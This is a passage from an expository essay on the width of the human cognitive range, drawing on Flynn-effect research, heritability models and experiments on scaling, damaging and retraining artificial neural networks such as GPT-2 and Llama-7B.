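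The speed of human evolution seems to support this. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived perhaps six million years ago, a short time compared with the hundreds of millions of years in which animals have had brains. Either ape brains already contained most of what human thinking requires, in which case extending it was fairly easy, or the important changes evolved within those six million years. In both cases, most of the time between the first brains and human ability had already passed when that ancestor lived, but most of the gain in ability had not necessarily occurred.

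Six million years is still about 240,000 generations of 25 years each, with thousands of individuals carrying new variants in every generation. A few successful changes after that many trials don't show that such changes are easy to find. Engineers can make changes deliberately and test them much faster than evolution, but they also need a way to tell which changes help.

The value of a small change also depends on the system it is made to. Yudkowsky compares this to an innovation that costs a million dollars and makes everything a company does 1 per cent better, which is well worth buying for a company worth a billion dollars but not for one worth ten million. Likewise, ARHGAP11B may have contributed a great deal to a brain that was already close to human, but it does much less for a mouse. Someone building a machine that is more like a mouse's brain than an ape's would still have most of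 the work to do, even if the last step to Einstein's level turned out to be short.

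## The Flynn effect, a large rise in test scores without a change in genes

During human evolution, genes, brains and abilities changed together. But in the twentieth century, scores on intelligence tests rose by about two standard deviations while people's genes stayed almost the same. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s.

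### Dutch conscripts and four million other people

The rise is easy to miss because test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they issue a new version. Researchers can detect it by giving the same people an old version and a new one. People score higher on the old version because it compares them with an earlier sample that performed worse. Researchers can also give an unchanged test to successive generations.

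Armies that test every conscript are a good source of the second kind of evidence. Flynn's 1987 comparison of 14 countries included the Netherlands, where the army gave 18-year-old men the same puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices year after year. Each puzzle shows a pattern of shapes with one missing, and the person picks the shape that completes it. The average score rose by about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. Most young Dutchmen took the test, so a change in who took it can't explain much of the rise.

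*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering nearly four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose on every kind of test, but by different amounts.

| Kind of test | Typical task | Gain per decade, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4.1 |
| Spatial | Recognise a cube after turning it | 3.0 |
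| Full-scale | A mixture of tasks | 2.8 |
| Crystallised | Name a country's capital | 2.1 |

These averages combine periods of faster and slower gains. Fluid scores rose by 0.93 points a year between 1924 and 1935, but by only 0.22 a year after 1985. Gains on crystallised tests almost stopped after 1987.

At about 3 points a decade, average scores rise 30 points in a century, so an average person from the 1910s would score about 70 by today's standards. According to the encyclopedia article *Flynn effect*, Americans tested in 1932 would average 80 on later norms. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, quoted in the article, observed that nearly a quarter of them would have appeared "deficient".

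### Why selection can't explain it

Breeders predict how far a trait will move in one generation with a simple formula:

change in the average = heritability × (average of the parents − average of the population).

A rise of thirty points in a century is 7.5 points per generation of 25 years. If the heritability of IQ is 50 per cent, selection alone could produce that rise only if the parents in each generation, counted once per child, averaged 15 points above the population they came from. That would happen if only the highest-scoring 38 per cent of people had children, four generations in a row.

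No genetic change that could explain the rise in scores took place, and the small change that researchers have found is in the opposite direction. Flynn and Shayer (2017) cite a study in Iceland in which genes that predict education became slightly less common from one generation to the next.

Scores may also have risen a little because people began to marry outside their own village. Children of unrelated parents are less likely to inherit two faulty copies of the same gene, so they might score higher even if no variant became more or less common. Pietschnig and Voracek cite a calculation that this could add no more than about 3 points in 50 years, even under ideal conditions.

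### Brothers in Norway

In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested the genetic explanations by comparing brothers. They used army test scores for most Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Among first-born sons, the average score rose for birth years up to 1975 and then fell.

Some researchers had attributed such falls to less able parents having more children. Suppose that sons score 110 in half of all families and 90 in the other half. With one son per family, the average is 100. If the lower-scoring families have three sons each instead, the average drops to (110 + 3 × 90) / 4 = 95, but brothers within each family still have the same score. Full brothers inherit their genes at random from the same two parents, so younger brothers have no worse genes on average than older ones. A change in who has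 children, or in who moves to the country, therefore can't produce a trend from older to younger brothers.

In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) first adjusted for birth order, because later-born sons usually score lower. Scores among brothers rose and then fell, with the same turning point as scores between families, but the fall was much smaller. They then studied families whose first two children were boys and made further corrections, including one for men with missing scores, who became more common towards the end of the period and tended to have low-scoring brothers. After these corrections, the trends within and between families matched.

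How closely the two methods agree depends on the corrections, but both found a rise and then a fall. The result covers only 30 years of births in one country and doesn't identify what changed in the environment. It also doesn't establish that the men's abilities declined, because a test that is becoming outdated could produce the same pattern. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (2025) reports that the Norwegian army has used the same pattern puzzles, word questions and mathematics problems since 1954. The fall came mainly from the word and number questions. A younger brother sees the same words a few years later, when they are slightly more dated.

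Scores have fallen elsewhere too. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found falls in seven European countries and an analysis that found them in 13 countries on four continents. In Denmark, scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s and had begun to fall by the early 2000s. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes several proposed explanations for the Nordic falls, including calculators and outdated vocabulary.

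Outdated words in the tests can't explain all of the decline. In three large samples of German secondary-school pupils, scores on reasoning with shapes, which doesn't depend on vocabulary, fell by about 5 points a decade between 2012 and 2022. That period includes the pandemic school closures, so this decline may be a poor guide to the longer trend.

### What a year of school adds

More schooling is an obvious possible cause of the rise, but comparing people who stayed in school with people who left early exaggerates the effect of schooling, because children who do well on tests tend to stay longer. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, in which researchers had dealt with this problem in one of three ways.

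Some studies tested the same people before and after they received different amounts of schooling, and compared those who started with equal scores. An extra year added about 1 point. Others used changes in the law, such as a higher school-leaving age, that forced some children to stay in school whatever their ability. In those, the gain was about 2 points a year. The rest compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart, and found a gain of about 5 points.

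If average schooling grew by six years over a century and each year added 2 points, schooling would add 12 points, or 40 per cent of the rise. This assumes that every additional year helps as much as the ones in the studies. The third method gives a larger figure, but it tests children soon after the extra year, and some of the benefit may fade.

Schooling also doesn't explain the pattern of gains well. Pietschnig and Voracek point out that school should help most with knowledge, yet fluid scores rose about twice as fast as crystallised ones. Scores have risen even in children too young for school. But adults gained more than children on fluid and spatial tests, which suggests that something after early childhood contributed, and this may include longer schooling.

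Exposure to screens and machines also makes a weak explanation, because scores in rural Kenya rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998, when few people there had much modern technology. People may also have become more willing to guess on multiple-choice tests instead of leaving hard questions blank. The studies that measured guessing found that it contributed to the gains, but substantial gains remained without it.

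### Brains grew as well

Brain development can change across generations even if genes don't. Better food and fewer infections made people taller, and could also have improved brain development. Pietschnig and Voracek cite an estimate that the brain accounts for up to 87 per cent of a newborn's energy use, so a baby fighting off disease may have less energy for its brain. Less exposure to lead may have added 4 or 5 IQ points in the United States since the 1970s. Exposure had been increasing before then, so lead can't explain the earlier gains and may have made them smaller.

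In *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants*, DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues (2024) looked for growth across generations in brain scans of 3,226 people from a long-running health study in a Massachusetts town. After adjustment for age and sex, the space inside the skull averaged 1,234 millilitres in people born in the 1930s and 1,321 millilitres in people born in the 1970s, an increase of 7 per cent. Most of the increase remained after adjustment for height.

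The correlation of 0.25 between brain volume and IQ gives a rough estimate of how many points that could explain.

1. The SD of skull volume in the sample was about 125 millilitres, so the increase was 87 / 125 = 0.70 SDs.
2. The predicted gain is 0.70 × 0.25 × 15 = 2.6 points.
3. At 2.8 points a decade, scores should have risen by about 11 points over those 40 years of births.

Growth in volume would then explain about a quarter of the rise. The standard deviation of 125 millilitres includes the difference between the sexes. Using the standard deviation within one sex, about 98 millilitres, raises the estimate to 3.3 points, and using the weaker correlation between siblings lowers it again.

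Even this may be an overestimate. Men in the sample had 155 millilitres more skull volume than women, nearly twice the difference between the generations, but men don't have the higher IQs that the correlation predicts.

It is also unclear whether the extra space contains more neurons. Grey matter, which holds the cell bodies of the cortex's neurons, was 2 per cent larger in the later-born group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. White matter, which consists mostly of connecting fibres, was 8 per cent larger.

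The paper reports a larger change in the cortex, which became 21 per cent thinner after adjustment for age. But the unadjusted thickness was almost the same in every generation, at 2.08 to 2.12 millimetres. The people born in the 1930s were about 70 when scanned, and those born in the 1970s were about 46, so this result depends heavily on how well the researchers corrected for ageing. Skull volume hardly changes in adulthood, so it is a safer measure. The participants were mostly white, healthy and well educated, so the trend may have been different among other Americans.

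So brains did change physically. The change in volume can explain only a modest part of the gain in scores, but better nutrition and health could also have worked partly through finer improvements that scans of this kind can't show, such as healthier synapses in children who had enough to eat. The genetic plan stayed the same, so the Flynn effect is stronger evidence that scores can differ greatly with the same plan than that they can with the same finished brain.

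### What the extra points measure

Flynn himself doubted at first that the higher scores meant people had become more intelligent. With an average of 100, about one person in 2,300 has an IQ of at least 150. If the average rises by 20 points, as it did among the Dutch conscripts, the proportion rises to about one in 44. He argued that a country with so many new geniuses should be in the middle of an unmistakable cultural renaissance, and he saw no sign of one.

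If people in the 1910s averaged 70 by today's standards, half of them scored in the range where doctors now consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. But they ran farms and households, learned trades and followed the rules of complicated games. Flynn concluded that their low scores couldn't mean what the same scores would mean today.

Flynn later attributed the difference to habits of thought. A common type of test question asks what two things, such as a dog and a rabbit, have in common. The best answer is that both are mammals. Someone in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is true and more useful, but earns fewer points. Modern schools and jobs train people to sort things into abstract categories and reason about imaginary cases, and both skills raise test scores. By Flynn's figures, American children gained about 24 points on such questions between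 1947 and 2002, but only about 2 on arithmetic.

A rise in *g* alone does not easily explain such uneven gains. It should raise scores most on the tests that correlate most strongly with *g*. If *g* rose by one SD, a test that correlates with it at 0.8 should gain 0.8 SDs, and one that correlates at 0.4 should gain 0.4.

Pietschnig and Voracek found smaller gains on tests more closely related to *g*. But they counted crystallised tests as the closest and fluid tests as the least close, so this finding largely repeats the difference in gains between knowledge and reasoning tests. Many psychologists consider pattern puzzles like Raven's among the best measures of *g*, and if they are right, the ranking would be quite different.

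Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, avoided this crude ranking by estimating how strongly each of 11 subtests was related to *g*. They used data on 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who took one or more of three versions of a children's test between 1957 and 1999. The gains weren't strictly proportional to those estimates, because non-verbal subtests gained more than expected and verbal ones less. The familiar pattern of larger non-verbal gains appeared when the researchers compared versions of the test, but not when they compared children born at different times.

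A more formal approach is to test for measurement invariance. A test is invariant if two people with the same underlying ability can expect the same score on every part of it, whatever year they were born. Suppose a man tested in 1967 and a man tested in 1999 have the same verbal ability, but the second does better on questions about what things have in common. Then something other than verbal ability has raised his score, and the difference between the two generations' scores doesn't reflect that ability alone.

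Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked this in five datasets, including Dutch adults tested in 1967 and 1999 and Dutch children tested in 1982 and 1993. Invariance failed because some but not all subtests had become easier for later generations than their underlying abilities would predict. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the Norwegian army's test, where neither the rise nor the fall in scores appears to reflect a change in general ability.

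The gains are still real despite these failures. A person who has become much better at abstract classification can do something their great-grandparents couldn't, and that skill is useful in science and in many jobs. But a 30-point gap between two generations doesn't mean the same thing as a 30-point gap between two people today, who grew up with similar schools and tests.

Either explanation makes it harder to infer the width of the human cognitive range from brains. If the gains are mostly real ability, performance changed a great deal in three or four generations while the brain's design stayed nearly fixed. If they mostly reflect familiarity with a style of question, IQ scores can move by two SDs without much change in whatever Yudkowsky wanted his line to measure.

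### How a highly heritable trait can change so much

The Flynn effect seemed to contradict the high heritability of IQ. If genes account for 64 per cent of the variance, environments account for at most 36 per cent. The standard deviation (SD) of environmental effects is then √0.36 × 15 = 9 points. A rise of 30 points would require the average environment to improve by 30 / 9 = 3.3 SDs. A typical upbringing today would then have to be better than all but one in 2,300 upbringings a century ago.

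One answer is that heritability describes only differences within a single generation, so an improvement that reaches everyone equally can raise the average without changing heritability. But this doesn't explain why the rise was so large.

In 2001 the economist William Dickens and Flynn proposed that people's abilities affect their environments. In their example, a slightly taller child enjoys basketball a little more, plays more often, makes the school team and gets coaching. The small advantage grows, and because it began with genes for height, researchers comparing twins would attribute the whole advantage to genes.

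They added what they called a social multiplier, in which each person's improvement becomes part of everyone else's environment. When television made basketball popular, more people played, the general standard improved, and everyone had to play better to keep up.

A simple version of the model shows how this might work for IQ. Let *d* be a person's distance from an IQ of 100, and let *a* be the distance of the population's average from 100. Then

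*d* = genes + luck + (2/3) × *d* + (1/5) × *a*.

The third term means that for every point someone is ahead, they find surroundings that add two thirds of a point. The fourth means that everyone gains a fifth of a point when the average rises by one.

Within a generation, start with an average of 100, so *a* is zero.

1. Rearranging the formula gives *d* = 3 × (genes + luck). The response of the environment triples every initial advantage.
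2. Suppose that the direct effects of genes have an SD of 4 points and those of luck an SD of 3. Together they have an SD of √(4² + 3²) = 5, which the environment triples to 15.
3. Genes account for 4² / 5² = 64 per cent of the variance. But someone who is 12 points ahead because of their genes got only 4 of those points from the genes directly. The other 8 came from the surroundings that the first 4 led to.

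Now suppose that something new, such as longer schooling, directly adds 4 points to everybody's score. The average then satisfies *a* = 4 + (2/3) × *a* + (1/5) × *a*, which gives *a* = 30. The average has risen by 30 points, but heritability is still 64 per cent because everyone's score rose by the same amount. An outside advantage of 4 points is only 1.3 SDs of luck, and about one person in 11 in the first generation would already have had at least that much.

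These numbers were chosen to produce the right answer, so they show only that high heritability and large environmental gains are compatible. Pietschnig and Voracek think the model fits the pattern of gains well, but note that nobody had tested it directly. Critics doubt that the feedback is strong enough to work so quickly. The result is also sensitive to the feedback's strength. If everyone gained a tenth of a point instead of a fifth for each point the average rose, the same 4 points would grow to only 17.

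### Bessis and the shared blueprint

The French mathematician David Bessis, who wrote *Mathematica* about how mathematicians think, goes further than Flynn. He argues that people share one functional blueprint and that the huge differences in mathematical ability come mainly from how people learn to use their minds. In his account, good mathematicians have spent years training their intuition by imagining things, noticing where the picture is wrong and correcting it. Other people don't see much of this training, which often starts in early childhood, so they mistake the result for inborn talent.

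This is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's inference. Both start from the similarity of human brains, but Yudkowsky concludes that the gap between people must be small, while Bessis accepts that the gap is large and looks for its cause in what people do with similar brains. The Flynn effect gives Bessis some support, since new habits of abstract thought seem to have greatly raised test scores without a change in genes.

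The strongest reply is that identical twins are more alike in ability than fraternal twins, and polygenic scores help predict which of two siblings will do better. Neither should be true if the relevant mental habits were unrelated to genes.

Bessis could borrow an answer from Dickens and Flynn. A child who is genetically a little more patient, or a little fonder of puzzles, may spend thousands more hours playing with ideas, and the resulting ability would show up as genetic in twin studies. Most of the ability would still come from practice, just as 8 of the 12 points in the numerical example come from the surroundings. But by giving this answer, Bessis would concede that people differ genetically in something that matters for mathematics. The answer also fits the view of Tooby and Cosmides, who expect people to share the same mechanisms with different settings.

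We can't tell from the Flynn effect how far better habits would close the gaps between people. Pietschnig and Voracek cite studies that found a narrower spread of scores in Austria, Denmark, Norway, Spain and the United States, though other studies found no narrowing. Improvements that reached almost everyone raised the average enormously, but large differences remained. That could be because the remaining differences are mostly genetic, or because schools teach everyone to classify dogs and rabbits but leave children to pick up the habits Bessis describes by chance. An experiment that taught those habits to randomly chosen children and followed them for years would help show which explanation is right.

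## Artificial neural networks that share one design but differ widely in ability

Engineers can copy an artificial neural network exactly, or build another to the same design, and then change its size, its training or a single connection. A similar experiment with humans would require raising several copies of the same child with different brains, schools or injuries, which nobody can do.

Two participants in the debate about the human cognitive range have suggested looking at artificial neural networks. One, who thinks most differences between people come from harmful mutations, wondered how widely scores would vary if someone made random changes to a good network's design and training. The other, Raphael Roche, reminded tickybob that a language model can have the same number of neurons before and after training.

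GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a measured example of Roche's point. It predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a list of about 50,000. Researchers measure its errors with perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between. An untrained network gives every token nearly the same chance, so its perplexity would be about 50,000. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports a perplexity of 11.5 for the trained GPT-2 on simple stories. Training changes the strengths of the connections, but not their number or layout.

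### Six times as many parameters

Developers predict the effect of size with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the results of many training runs. The best-known one comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵃ + *B* / *D*ᵇ.

- *L* is the loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.
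- *N* is the number of parameters, or connection strengths.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs.

The 2022 constants are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann's software had stopped before it reached the best values. Hoffmann's paper had also rounded *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the last term by 13 per cent for a typical amount of text.

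| Constants | *E* | *A* | *a* | *B* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Multiplying *N* by six, tickybob's figure for the gap between an average person and a genius, divides the second term by 6ᵃ, which is 6^0.3478 = 1.86 with the newer constants. For a model with a billion parameters, this reduces the second term from 0.357 to 0.192.

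| Change in size | Fall in loss, 2022 constants | Fall in loss, 2024 constants | Fall in perplexity, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion to 6 billion parameters | 0.164 | 0.166 | 15% |
| 70 billion to 420 billion parameters | 0.039 | 0.038 | 4% |

The two sets of constants agree closely here, but how much a sixfold increase helps depends heavily on the starting point. The first row is more reliable because Hoffmann's models had between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters.

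The same formula can be used to compare the effects of size and experience. Increasing the billion-parameter model's training text sixfold from 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.171, almost exactly as much as increasing its parameters sixfold would.

A fall in loss doesn't translate directly into ability. OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two models from the same family, give a rough idea of how ability changes with size. OLMo-7B has about five and a half times as many parameters. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions that mostly have four possible answers, OLMo-1B gets 61 per cent right and OLMo-7B gets 73 per cent. Guessing would get about 25 per cent. The models may also differ in other ways, such as their training text.

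Researchers have continued to check the 2022 work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the key results hold under three ways of counting parameters. But *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes systematic biases in another of the methods Hoffmann's team used.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, raise a more serious doubt about extending the formula to much larger models. They took four published sets of training runs and looked for constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard method. The resulting curves gave estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. This is partly because the standard method misses the best fit, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1 per cent of the best still differed 75-fold. The formula is therefore a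 poor guide to what a far larger model would need, though it is reasonable for a sixfold change inside the tested range.

### One connection in seven billion

A much smaller change can have a much larger effect. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion parameters, or weights. They found that setting one of these weights to zero made the model write gibberish, and they called that weight a "super weight".

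| Llama-7B | Average score on seven tests | Predicting the last word of a passage | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.7 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.1 |

The average score of 35 per cent overstates the damaged model's ability, because most of the tests are multiple choice and guessing earns some points.

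The super weight sits in an early layer, where it greatly amplifies one signal. That signal passes through all the later layers and lowers the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81 per cent. Without the super weight, its top choice is "the", at 9 per cent. When the researchers removed the weight but restored the large signal by hand, the average score recovered only to about 50 per cent, so the weight must also do something else.

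Yu's team also tried making the super weight larger, but the best settings raised the average score by well under one percentage point. Changing a single weight can thus destroy nearly all of the model's ability but barely improve it, much as with the genes whose faults cause severe disability.

Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each of nine models. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the weights that Yu's team had identified in five models, and all five collapsed. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights in the relevant layers, with no effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal, but the super weight in Llama-7B isn't its largest weight, so they may have removed the wrong ones in the second test.

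In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) switched off whole artificial neurons in 21 models. Switching off 3 to 45 well-chosen neurons was enough to wreck each model. The effect was often sudden. In one model with four critical neurons, switching off any three raised perplexity from 18 to at most 25, while switching off all four raised it to 1.6 million. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

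Some designs seem less fragile. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts. For a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) zeroed suspected super weights in several such models, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently. He suspects the others are less fragile because their training spreads work more evenly between the experts, but he hasn't tested this. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that mixture-of-experts models can still depend on very few experts.

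### Damage at random

These researchers all searched for the worst possible damage, but random damage is usually much milder. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that removed weights involved in harmful answers. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size, as a control, left the models' general abilities intact. Qin and colleagues switched off up to 1,000 random neurons in three models with about 70 billion parameters and saw only a gradual rise in perplexity. But by their count, a model of that size has over a billion neurons, so they switched off at most about one in a million.

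Larger doses do serious harm. Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed random neurons from the layers of GPT-2 that process each token separately.

| Share of these neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 11.5 |
| 30% | 102 |
| 50% | 300 |
| 70% | 1,126 |

They made only one random selection at each level, so another selection might have given quite different figures. Even so, the model with 30 per cent of these neurons missing was far better than an untrained one.

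These results suggest a partial answer to the question about random tampering. If someone made many copies of Llama-7B and deleted a random 1 per cent of the weights from each, about one copy in 100 would lose the super weight and write gibberish. The others would each lose about 70 million ordinary weights and probably do slightly worse than before. Most scores would lie close together near the top, with a few far below. Human scores look a little like this, since severe single-gene disorders such as untreated PKU add some very low scores to the ordinary range. But the ordinary human range is much wider than the main cluster of copies' scores, so random deletions of this kind don't reproduce it.

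### More training for the same network

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether the most important weights are the best ones to adjust. They trained OLMo-1B on about 2,250 ARC-Easy questions and tested it on new ones. When they adjusted only the 100 most important weights, its score fell from 61 per cent to 25 per cent, no better than guessing. When they adjusted 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer, its score rose to 64 per cent, though they ran that test only once.

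LoRA, a method that makes coordinated changes to whole layers by training a small set of extra numbers, gave a better result. It raised the score to 67 per cent in one run, but the average over ten runs was only 63 per cent. So changing the weights whose removal does the most harm can be a poor way to improve a network, which fits Grace's comparison with broken rocket cars.

Further training can improve performance on hard problems much more than this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had further trained a language model of 671 billion parameters, which had so far learned mainly by predicting text, without changing the number of parameters. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong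 school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 21.

Not all of that gain was new knowledge. The model could already solve some of the problems before the extra training, so it may have become more reliable at methods that had worked only occasionally. It also learned to write much longer solutions, so it used more computation on each problem. A person who learned to check their work and keep trying for an hour would also score higher without a different brain.

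Schooling likewise raises people's scores without changing the brain's basic design, but no year of school is known to have an effect this large. The network started with unusually uneven abilities, because it had been trained on a vast amount of mathematical text but never on solving problems and having its answers graded.

### Where the comparison with brains fails

Artificial neural networks are counterexamples to the general claim that two systems with the same design and number of parts must perform alike. The premise that differences in ability are proportional to physical differences also fails for these networks, since changing one of Llama-7B's 7 billion weights can change its performance enormously. Someone could still defend both claims for brains, which differ from these networks in several ways.

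Setting a weight to zero in a finished network is more like a tiny stroke than a mutation. A mutation is present from conception and can affect every stage of the brain's growth, while the rest of the brain has years to adapt. A closer equivalent would be to change a line of the code that builds and trains the network, then retrain it from scratch. This would require a new training run for every mutation, and none of the experiments on damage did it.

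Brains also don't seem to have anything like a super weight. People lose neurons from the neocortex throughout adult life, and the death of a particular neuron doesn't suddenly make their speech incoherent. So the fragility of artificial networks is a poor guide to how much a small physical difference would harm a healthy person.

The scaling law is also hard to apply to brains because a parameter resembles a synapse more than a neuron, so six times the neurons need not mean six times the parameters. People also learn from far less language. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 146 million words, whereas Hoffmann's team trained their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on about 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly 10,000 times as much. The law's constants describe networks that learn from huge amounts of text, and nobody has measured the equivalent constants for children.

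### From board games to science questions

Grace's AI Impacts page reports that chess programs took roughly forty years to go from a rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion, and that Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. Checkers programs took about four decades to go from challenging a respectable amateur in 1952 to beating the second-highest-rated player ever in 1994. Grace warned that most of her examples were board games and that progress might be faster elsewhere. It has since been faster on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in November 2023. Experts answered 65 per cent correctly, skilled people from other fields 34 per cent even with internet access, and GPT-4 39 per cent. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored 77 per cent on a harder subset, on which experts it had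 recruited scored 70 per cent. AI thus went from slightly above the skilled outsiders to above the experts in ten months. This covers only part of the human range, because the outsiders were already highly educated and the experts differed from them mostly in having studied one subject for years.
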